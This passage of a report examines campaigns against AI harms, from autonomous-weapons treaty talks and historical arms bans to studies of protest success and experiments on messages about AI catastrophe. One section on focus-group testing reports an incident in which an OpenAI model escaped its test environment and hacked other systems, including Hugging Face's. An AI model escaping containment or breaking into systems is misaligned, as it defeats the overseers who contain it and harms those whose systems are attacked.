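In 2026 the number of states in favour rose to 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. A yes vote commits a state to little, since the first resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025. That switch matters more than the change in the total, because the United States is among the countries that can build the weapons at scale.

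The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set that year as the deadline for launching treaty negotiations. In August the UN and the Red Cross had jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 countries that supported or were open to such an instrument. Russia held up the opening day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States suggested five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines.

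*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the final text is public and other reports agree on the outcome.

| When | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would largely spell out existing law |
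| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. The group now has 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it binds them. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended this as a significant step. The new mandate goes a little beyond the 2023 one, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But the majority gave up nearly everything it had asked for, with almost no concessions from the countries that objected.

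Russia argues that the laws of war already cover these weapons. Those laws require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm, so a weapon that cannot do this is illegal. Most governments reply that the drafters of those laws assumed a person would choose the target. A commander who does not know what a weapon will attack can hardly judge whether the attack is lawful.

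### The weapons reach the battlefield

The first widely discussed case of a possible autonomous attack came from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating fighters there the year before, and described the drones as able to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen its own target or killed anyone, and the manufacturer's head denied that the drone attacked people autonomously.

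Five years later the evidence is still unclear, partly because writers use the word "autonomous" differently. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes a growing use of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. NPR describes the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous, with humans still in control. According to the UN, drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026. Activists themselves say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in only a few cases (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026).

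Under the UN's definition, then, most of the killing that people see is not yet done by the weapons the campaign wants to ban. The war in Ukraine has also given armies more to lose from a ban. Jamming breaks the link between pilot and drone, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is more useful. In the concession rule, F has grown since 2013, and the campaign has found little to add to the other side.

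### Blinding lasers and landmines

Campaigners often cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, because governments agreed to it before any army had used such weapons widely. Sweden and Switzerland raised the idea in the 1980s, and the ICRC gathered doctors and weapons experts to study it. By 1995 the United States was developing lasers that could blind, and a Chinese state company was offering one for sale. The Pentagon had long opposed a ban but changed its policy that September. In October the members of the convention that now hosts the autonomous weapons talks banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. They worked under the same consensus rule that applies to the current talks.

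The consensus rule therefore does not make an anticipatory ban impossible. But armies gave up little in 1995. They kept lasers for measuring distance, guiding bombs and disabling sensors, and the protocol does not cover blindness that these cause by accident. An army that used blinding lasers also had to expect enemies to use them against its own troops. The banned weapon was also easy to describe, whereas a piloted drone and an autonomous one can differ only in software, so an inspector could not tell them apart from the outside, and an army could switch from one to the other during a war.

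The 1997 landmine treaty, by contrast, banned a weapon that had already harmed people in dozens of countries. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. Campaigners could name victims and show photographs of children who had lost legs, which a campaign based on forecasts cannot do. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, brought worldwide press coverage to a minefield in Angola. The ICRC also weakened the military case for mines with a study of 26 conflicts, which concluded that mines had rarely decided a battle.

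Consensus talks had produced only modest limits on mines in 1996. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to write their own treaty banning anti-personnel mines within about a year. The negotiators allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, and 122 countries signed in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not join. The stigma around mines still influenced some countries that refused to sign, and American forces barely used anti-personnel mines for decades afterwards.

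The 98 countries open to binding rules on autonomous weapons would exceed two-thirds of the convention's 128 members if they all belonged to it and all voted yes. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the convention. As with the landmine treaty, the main producers would probably not join. Members may also leave a majority treaty if they feel less safe. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

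### The nuclear freeze and *The Day After*

The American nuclear freeze movement also campaigned against a predicted harm, nuclear war. Its founder, the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg, proposed in 1980 that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough to put on a ballot. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York, and that November voters in eight of the nine states with a freeze question approved it. The House passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate did not.

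President Reagan said that some of those behind the freeze movement wanted to weaken America. He won 49 states in 1984, and neither country ever adopted the freeze. But some historians and political scientists argue that the movement pushed him towards negotiation, noting that he proposed cuts in long-range missiles in May 1982, as the movement was growing. Others give more credit to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, or to American military spending. The 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles came four years after the movement's peak, so the movement's influence on it is hard to measure.

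In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among the films that drew attention to an issue, citing a 1989 study by the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak. Polls before and after the broadcast found little change in views on arms policy. Reagan had seen the film early and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He agreed with the film-makers about the danger, but he wrote that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent, a remedy the freeze campaigners opposed.

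Trippenbach and colleagues argue that abstract warnings about AI seldom move people, and that a film about nuclear war did because viewers already had something to compare it with. Everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many millions had lived through the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. Even without personal memories of the war, pictures and stories were probably enough, because more than half of Americans in 1983 were too young to remember it and bombers had not attacked their mainland. The same reasoning fits blinding lasers, since anyone can imagine going blind.

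Campaigners against autonomous weapons had no real attack like Hiroshima to point to, so in 2017 Russell and his colleagues depicted a fictional one. Footage from Ukraine now shows drones chasing soldiers, which makes the danger easier to picture, although a person is usually steering them.

### What the campaign has changed

Some national policies on autonomous weapons have appeared since 2012, but the campaign cannot take credit for all of them. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, too soon for the report to have caused it. The directive, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to review certain systems but does not ban them. Belgium's parliament called for a ban in 2018. China said the same year that it wanted to prohibit the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development, which would leave it free to build a stockpile.

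Company promises have been less stable. The campaign welcomed Google's 2018 pledge and urged the company to support a treaty publicly, but Google abandoned the pledge in 2025. In July 2018, thousands of researchers, Google DeepMind and more than a hundred other organisations promised not to help build lethal autonomous weapons. Anthropic kept to its own refusal in 2026 despite serious consequences, but it argued mainly that Claude was unreliable and hardly appealed to the campaign's principle.

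The most widespread change is in vocabulary. Pentagon officials who fought Anthropic still said they did not want weapons operating without human involvement, and OpenAI and Google both mention human control or oversight in their military contracts. When a government uses these words, its critics can hold it to them. But "appropriate" control can mean whatever a commander decides, and governments have agreed on the phrase more easily than on a rule.

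No binding treaty on autonomous weapons exists. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some of these weapons are already easy to buy or build, even for individuals and criminal groups. The expert group has until the end of 2028 to write its text, and Russia or the United States can reject that text too.

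## Why some campaigns succeed and others fail

The campaign against autonomous weapons has had a Nobel laureate among its founders, a widely watched film and, in 2026, 163 favourable votes in a UN committee, but it has not produced a treaty. Residents of Peculiar, Missouri, stopped a $1.5 billion data centre within months. The two campaigns differ in so many ways that comparing them explains little, so several groups of researchers have compared dozens of campaigns.

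### Forty-three campaigns

The largest comparison is by Pi and colleagues. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for words such as "protest", "lawsuit" and "strike", and added cases from two academic collections and the news. After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates. They kept only cases in which identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable company or public body, which excluded manifestos, scholarly critiques and general online arguments. They stopped at 43 cases, when new ones no longer added anything to their categories.

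One researcher coded every case from news reports, official statements and court documents, and two others each checked half. The coder and checkers disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the checker had found sources the coder had missed, and settled these by discussion.

Their table of outcomes shows that 30 of the 43 campaigns had produced some change, such as compensation, a repaired system or a new rule. In 16 of those 30, someone withdrew a system or a plan. Six campaigns won a symbolic response at most, and seven were undecided. The 70 percent success rate is far above the one-quarter that King cites for prominent boycotts. Failed campaigns seldom reach a database or a newspaper, which probably explains most of the gap.

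Pi and colleagues found five factors that affected whether a campaign gained or lost momentum:

- **Harm that people can see and trace.** Rejected job applicants have sued Workday, whose software screens candidates for thousands of employers. Responsibility is spread so widely that the case is still open after three years.
- **Coalition and visibility.** Allies and press coverage make it more expensive for an institution to do nothing.
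- **The institution's costs and alternatives.** An institution gives way sooner when it has something else to use and little to lose.
- **Enforcement.** Authors whose pirated books Anthropic had used won a settlement of at least $1.5 billion because American copyright law gave them a court that could order payment.
- **Framing.** Lawyers and campaigners who presented the Character.AI lawsuits as a pattern drew attention to a recurring risk, where a single suit might have looked like one family's misfortune.

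### Quick wins and stalled campaigns

Four of the cases ended within about a year. In December 2020 an algorithm at Stanford's hospital left front-line doctors out of the first round of Covid vaccinations, and the hospital dropped it within days of their protest. In August 2020 the British government withdrew an algorithm that had lowered nearly 40 percent of A-level grades and replaced it with teachers' assessments. An American eating-disorder charity, NEDA, shut down a chatbot that had given weight-loss tips to people seeking help. A South Korean company, Scatter Lab, suspended its chatbot Lee Luda, which had produced hate speech and used private messages from a dating app. In all four cases, people were already being harmed, one institution was clearly responsible, and it could easily stop using the system.

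Pi and colleagues contrast the successful campaigns with three that stalled despite strong coalitions and wide publicity. Consumer groups opposed facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, but the authorities had already paid for the system, and a court let the project continue on grounds of public security. Google and Amazon staff opposed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract that forbids the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development asked an industry to halt its main business. The researchers point to two obstacles in these cases: the harm was still only predicted, and the demand threatened something central to the institution.

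These cases suggest that how much a campaign threatens an institution matters more than whether the harm has happened yet. San Francisco banned police facial recognition before its police were using it, and Peculiar, Missouri, rejected a proposed data center before it was built. Apple announced in August 2021 that it would scan photos on customers' phones for images of child abuse, paused the plan a month later when privacy groups objected, and eventually cancelled it. New Zealand's government dropped a model for predicting which children were at risk before putting it to use. In each case the harm was still a forecast, and the decision-maker gave up something it did not yet depend on.

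### Can one strength make up for a weakness?

Pi and colleagues also claim that a surplus in one factor cannot make up for a lack of another. A strong coalition cannot replace an enforceable law, and clear evidence of harm is not enough if the institution has no workable alternative.

The concession rule, S + C + G > F + W + T, only seems to contradict them. It adds its terms, so a large loss of staff can make up for the absence of lawsuits, but each term on the left is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Publicity and allies mostly raise the probability. Suppose a boycott could cost a company at most $1 million, and the contract it opposes earns $50 million. If campaigners raise the chance of a full boycott from 10 to 100 percent, they add $900,000 to the left side, and the company keeps the contract.

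A campaign that lacks one kind of leverage can succeed with another, but a bigger coalition can't make up for having none. Google's employees got the company to end its part in Project Maven without help from a court or regulator, because the company feared losing engineers. So not every campaign needs all five factors.

They also argue that evidence of harm matters most at the start of a campaign, and enforcement matters most after it has won a ruling or a promise. Their main example is a lawsuit in Idaho over a formula that cut disabled people's budgets for care at home. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 the state agreed to replace the formula. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for failing to do so, and the work was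 still unfinished in 2026.

Enforcement matters less when an institution no longer wants what it gave up. That may be why Amazon's ban on police use of its facial recognition software outlasted Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons, though both were voluntary.

### What the comparison cannot show

The study covers only campaigns that left a public record, as Pi and colleagues acknowledge. They also do not estimate how much each factor matters. Their table lists who protested, about what, how the institution responded and what happened, but it doesn't score the cases on the five factors, so readers can't use it to count how often a factor went with success. The researchers drew the factors from the same cases the factors are meant to explain. Hindsight is a particular problem for the availability of alternatives, since an alternative is easier to notice after somebody has used it.

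The durations also need care, because a case that ended in the year it began has a duration of zero whether or not it won anything. Three of the 13 such cases won nothing: a campaign against police facial recognition in Hyderabad, a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, and the pause letter.

### What other studies add

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns to end the use of particular algorithms, 24 of which succeeded. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments used on people who might not know about them. A standalone product such as a chatbot was easier to drop than a system that other work depended on, such as one that allocates care. Press coverage could be decisive. Oregon's child-welfare agency halted a four-year-old trial of a risk-scoring tool two weeks after an Associated Press report; a US senator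 had also asked about racial bias. Campaigns that went through the courts often took years. In an Idaho case, the plaintiffs' lawyers worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts.

Johnson and colleagues counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it, so success in this study can mean very little. PredPol, a company whose software predicted where crimes would happen, lost the Los Angeles police as a customer but still had contracts with dozens of cities. It changed its name a month later, and another police supplier eventually bought its technology. When courts ruled against an algorithm in Arkansas, the state paid the whole settlement, so the vendor had little reason to stop selling it elsewhere.

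*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) lists nine kinds of actor that can influence an AI company: managers, workers and investors inside it, and partners and competitors, industry bodies, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments outside. It concludes that these groups achieve most when they act together. In its account, a leak to reporters makes it safer for other employees to speak, and they then turn their concern into a demand by signing a letter. That sequence preceded the end of Google's work on both Maven and Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China.

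The same sequence failed elsewhere. Microsoft employees published a letter against bidding for the Pentagon's $10 billion JEDI cloud contract, but the company bid anyway. About 6,000 Amazon employees, more than had signed over Maven, asked the company to stop supplying AI for oil extraction. Shareholders proposed a resolution making the same case, but Amazon continued. The size of the business at stake, not the number of signatures, distinguishes these cases from Maven. Cihon and colleagues also warned in 2021 that staff would lose influence if AI engineers became easier to replace. Many Google employees give this explanation for their defeat in 2026.

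Evidence from inside companies is rarer. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people at 13 companies about what had persuaded their employers to spend more on making AI fair and safe. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press. Several kept lists of other companies' public failures to show their managers. One said that companies worry even about lawsuits they would win, because a court can make them hand over embarrassing documents. But fear of publicity also led one company to hide its work on responsible AI in case journalists found fault with it.

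The interviewees were mostly staff who wanted more of this work, and the concessions they described, such as testing for bias, cost much less than giving up a customer. The interviews therefore support the view that publicity wins cheap concessions. All four studies agree on this point, but they are not fully independent, because Pi and colleagues took cases from Johnson and colleagues, whom they cite in 14 of their 43 case summaries.

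### How institutions push back

Pi and colleagues sort the responses of companies and public bodies into six kinds.

| Response | Example | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Workday argued that it only supplied software and that employers made the hiring decisions | A court rejected the argument |
| Deny or play down the harm | A NEDA executive accused a user of inventing the chatbot's bad advice | The charity shut the chatbot down |
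| Close off ways to complain | Clearview AI, which sells face searches, said European privacy law did not apply to it | Regulators fined it, and it has largely avoided paying |
| Defend the system | Prime Minister Boris Johnson called the A-level results "robust" and "dependable" | The government withdrew them within days |
| Keep it secret | Idaho called its care formula a trade secret | The state agreed to replace it five years after the lawsuit began |
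| Concede a little, or slowly | Amazon appealed a €32 million French fine for monitoring warehouse staff too closely | The monitoring continued during the appeal |

Most of these arguments failed when somebody tested them, but they gave institutions time. While an institution denies a harm, the people who suffered it must pay to prove it, and many cannot afford to.

Clearview's defence worked best because it relied on having no office or assets in the EU that regulators could seize, rather than on persuading anyone. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined the company a total of €95.7 million for misusing Europeans' photographs. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group Noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview's executives, whom European authorities might be able to reach if they travel to Europe.

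### China, jobs and crime

Companies and governments can also respond to a moral argument about AI by changing the subject, most often to the race with China. That response has a poor record when the people deciding have other reasons to say no. The Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws despite the China argument, and counties have continued to refuse data centres. Google cited global competition when it dropped its weapons pledge, but it had already returned to military work.

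Arguments about a loss close to home have done better than arguments about losing a technological race. Maine's governor vetoed a pause on data centres because of one town that had lost its mill. New Orleans loosened its ban on facial recognition when violent crime was rising, and European governments won exceptions to theirs by citing terrorism and missing people. Voters can picture a closed mill or a murder more easily than a lost race. But in each of these places a police force, a town or a government already wanted the technology, so the argument may have succeeded because of who was making it.

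Campaigners cannot assume that the public is on their side. Johnson and colleagues cite a survey in India in which 60 percent supported using facial recognition to identify protesters. In the United States, police unions and conservative groups paid for lobbying against bans.

### Money in elections

Companies have far more money than most of their critics. Cihon and colleagues expected them to use that money as tobacco and fossil-fuel companies had, and noted that some nonprofits working on AI depend on AI companies for funding.

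In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It favours a single national policy on AI over separate state laws, and said it had raised $125 million in 2025. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. The same month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards, so AI companies were funding both sides.

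Leading the Future resembles Fairshake, a committee that the cryptocurrency industry funded in 2024. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and both candidates lost. Its advertisements seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. An industry with an unpopular cause can punish an opponent without defending that cause to voters.

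Nearly all the candidates Fairshake supported won, but many were already favourites, and Brown was a Democrat in a state that Donald Trump carried easily, so the results don't show how much the spending mattered. Counting the winners backed by AI money in 2026 would have the same problem. The spending may have its main effect before anyone votes. A legislator who sees a colleague face millions of dollars in hostile advertising has a new reason to leave a bill alone, and only a large number of voters who care about AI could offset it.

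### Do companies gain when their critics are divided?

People who worry about present harms from AI, such as lost work and biased software, often argue with those who worry about future catastrophe. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, argue that this division benefits the AI industry. In their mathematical model, critics and industry fight a series of battles, and the loser of each gives ground until one side has none left. A side that splits into more parts has more ground to lose, but each part is weaker. The weakness matters more when the industry is much stronger than its critics, so in that case the critics do best as a single bloc.

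According to their formula, if the industry is four times as strong as its critics and consists of ten competing companies, the critics win 60 percent of the time when they are united, 39 percent when they split into two equal camps, and 8 percent when they split into three. The industry gains from unity too. If the ten companies combine into five groups of equal strength, even united critics win only 27 percent of the time.

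Uniting requires each member to make a sacrifice now, such as giving money or compromising, and benefits them only if the movement wins. Park and Tegmark show that members will hold back if they care mainly about the present, underestimate the harm, expect to profit from AI, or believe that the fight is already lost or already won. They quote leaders of AI companies whose remarks would encourage each of these attitudes, but concede that the quotations do not prove that the leaders intended to divide anyone. Their examples from other industries are stronger. Packaging companies founded Keep America Beautiful, whose advertisements blamed litter on individuals. Plastics companies promoted recycling, although less than a tenth of plastic is successfully recycled. Both efforts drew environmentalists' attention away from how much waste the companies produced.

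In the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state AI laws, Senator Cruz offered exemptions for children and artists. These would have removed the objections of two groups opposing the moratorium, but the coalition held together. Later proposals have kept the exemption for children, so people who worry about the most capable models may have to oppose these proposals without parents' support. Cruz may not have intended to divide the coalition, since offering exemptions is an ordinary way to win votes.

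The model's main weakness is that it assumes all the critics want the same outcome. A parent who wants a safer chatbot can get one while the development of more powerful models continues, and has no obvious reason to wait for the people who want that development to stop. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he leads one of the camps that would gain from unity.

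### Thirteen campaigns scored

Here are the five factors applied to thirteen campaigns. "Cheap" means the decision-makers gave up little by agreeing, and "enforceable" means somebody could compel the result. "Clear frame" means campaigners named a wrong, a culprit and a remedy.

| Campaign | Visible harm | Coalition | Cheap | Enforceable | Clear frame | Outcome | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
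| Google and Maven, 2018 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Won | Weapons pledge dropped in 2025 |
| Google's classified deal, 2026 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Lost | – |
| Face matching for police, 2018–20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Won | Mostly; IBM reinterpreted its promise |
| San Francisco's ban, 2019 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Won | Yes, but voters weakened oversight in 2024 |
| New Orleans's ban, 2020 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Won | Loosened in 2022 |
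| OpenAI's Pentagon contract, 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly won | Too early to tell |
| Character.AI and teenagers, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Won | So far |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Won | Yes |
| Senate vote on state AI laws, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Won | Under renewed attack |
| Hollywood's AI clauses, 2023 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly won | Until each contract expires |
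| Peculiar's data centre, 2024 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Won | Yes |
| Saline Township's data centre, 2025 | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Lost | Refusal lasted five weeks |
| Autonomous weapons treaty, since 2013 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Lost so far | – |

The campaigns that won differed most clearly from those that lost in how much they required the target to give up. All eight that required little won at least part of their demand. Of the four that required a lot, two lost outright, Saline gave way when a lawsuit made its refusal expensive, and New Orleans loosened its ban after 19 months. Coalitions and clear frames do not explain the difference, because nearly every campaign had both, including two of the three that lost. Visible harm seems to help without being necessary, since all three campaigns that had it won, but so did four of the seven that lacked it.

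The scores were assigned with the results already known, so a concession may have been rated cheap because someone made it. The score for Maven is the least exposed to this bias because Google wrote its sales forecast before the protest. The thirteen campaigns are also well known, so ten wins among them is not a representative success rate.

Framing may still matter because it implies a remedy, and some remedies are a greater burden than others. Calling facial recognition biased led to a request for better software, which was a small burden on the companies. When it was called a threat to freedom, the request was for a ban, a much greater burden on the police.

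Character.AI fits this pattern worst. It closed its main feature to about a tenth of its users, a real loss for a small company, before any court had found it liable. But its harms were the most visible of any company in the table, and a bill in the Senate might soon have imposed the same rule, so it could also expect to lose a lot by resisting. Anthropic, which is not in the table because no campaign forced its decision, is even harder to explain. By its own account, it lost billions of dollars in business by refusing the Pentagon two uses of its model. Cost explains much of what companies do under pressure, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's decision to give up that much business to keep its own rule.

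## Does a warning of catastrophe move people? Experiments and polls

Campaigners who warn of catastrophic risk (mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control) want companies to slow or stop their main business over a harm that has not happened. Few companies will agree to that unless refusing becomes very expensive, so the campaigners need many people to sign petitions, march and vote. Several recent experiments tested whether warnings of catastrophe persuade people to do these things.

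### Choosing between messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans using 18 short messages about AI. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, a term for extinction and outcomes about as bad. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question showed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the strongest and the weakest as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In the simplest version of this method, called maximum difference scaling, a message's score is

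(times chosen as strongest − times chosen as weakest) ÷ times shown

Jobs scored highest and children second, with little difference between the three messages about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or next to last in most groups of respondents, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The method stops people from calling everything important, but it measures only relative strength. Every question produces one strongest and one weakest message, so some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would make people protest. Three messages per theme are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say. One badly received line about a chatbot therapist pulled the average for mental health well below zero, and a better line about extinction might have raised the average for that theme.

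Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in early 2026 with 3,467 British adults. The group reports in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* that it tested 11 arguments and measured people's willingness to act. AI's effect on the environment scored highest, at 100 on the group's index. Job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index appears to rate each argument against the strongest one, so 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

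If the group divided its participants evenly, about 300 people read each argument. When a quarter of 300 people sign a petition, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so a repeat of the experiment could easily reorder arguments that ranked close together.

Extinction came last in both tests, but the results for jobs differed. This may be because Trippenbach and colleagues did not test environmental harm and surveyed Americans rather than Britons. Their focus groups suggest another reason. People cared a great deal about losing work but seldom connected it with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. So even a widespread worry can put little pressure on a legislature.

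Social Change Lab also found that anger predicted action better than fear or anxiety. This is a correlation, and people who already sign petitions may be quicker to anger. *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (The Stanford Daily, 2026) reports that hopeful messages did best in climate research. Still, a link with anger would fit the idea that a moral framing works by giving people someone to blame. A data centre has a developer and a board that votes on it, while warnings of extinction often attribute the danger to a race between many companies and countries, which gives an angry person no obvious target. Neither trial tested this explanation.

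### Warnings that changed minds

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some headlines described AI as a catastrophic threat, others described its present harms, such as bias, and others its benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Respondents were still much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

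This result weakens the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that are already happening. The complaint may still be true of institutions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the experiments leave open how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Committees have limited time for hearings, so they can't take up two concerns at once as easily as one person can.

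A longer warning had a larger effect on a much less typical audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard, answered a moderator's objections for 35 minutes, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people present gave before and after the event. Kestin and Soares asked them how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went on largely unimpeded.

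The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. People who had heard little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

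These people had chosen to attend a lecture with a frightening title. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5 percent, though that question did not ask them to assume unimpeded development. The Harvard survey had no comparison group, the speaker helped write up the results, and people answered as soon as the event ended, when they may have felt pressure to agree. It does show that newcomers who listened for an hour did not reject the argument. Kestin and Soares could not show whether they still believed it a month later or acted on it.

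### The difference a real incident made

The American research firm Engagious tested scripts about AI in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they reacted to each passage. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first round took place on 28 and 29 July 2026. The script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

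On 13 and 20 August Engagious tried again, replacing the three executives with a newly revealed incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the effect was sizable and that people stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering. Participants began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

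Engagious reports no scores or participant numbers, and it changed more than one thing between the rounds. In the second script, it also added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced a weak argument, that AI makes people dumber, with a stronger one, that AI is dehumanising. Either change could have made the audience more receptive. But the result is consistent with other campaigns, in which a documented case had more effect than an expert's forecast.

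Participants in the first round supported six specific measures whether or not they feared catastrophe, a finding that may matter more to legislators. The measures included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred such measures to the general idea of more regulation because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules. A campaign for the six measures may therefore not need to convince anyone about extinction, but a campaign to halt development would need to, because people who don't fear catastrophe have much less reason to accept a halt.

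Engagious also tested the other side's arguments. Participants did not believe that AI would bring miraculous gains in health, food production and the economy, or that it would be a patient tutor for children. The China argument was more persuasive, because some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is not the remedy companies usually draw from that argument.

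### Why extinction may be hard to act on

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with things unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has tested any of the three directly on messages about AI.

The argument about death comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and cling to their existing beliefs. By this theory, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would catch people's attention and then make them push the message away. The theory is disputed, and in 2022 a multi-laboratory team failed to reproduce one of its classic experiments, although its defenders criticised the analysis. It also doesn't fit the message test well, because messages about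 weapons of mass destruction, which kill people too, scored better than messages about existential risk. In the focus groups, people repeatedly brought up the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Mentioning death does not by itself put people off, though the prospect of their own death might do so more than a stranger's.

People do underestimate exponential growth, and even educated people who know of this tendency still show it. Suppose that some measure of AI doubles every six months. In five years it doubles ten times, and

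2¹⁰ = 1,024

Someone who expects the same increase every six months, instead of a doubling, would predict only an elevenfold rise. A forecast of machines that rapidly improve themselves sounds absurd to that person. But forecasts of mass unemployment assume the same rapid progress, and jobs came first in the message test. Poor intuition for growth may explain why people think catastrophe is far off, but it does not explain why they choose one forecast over another.

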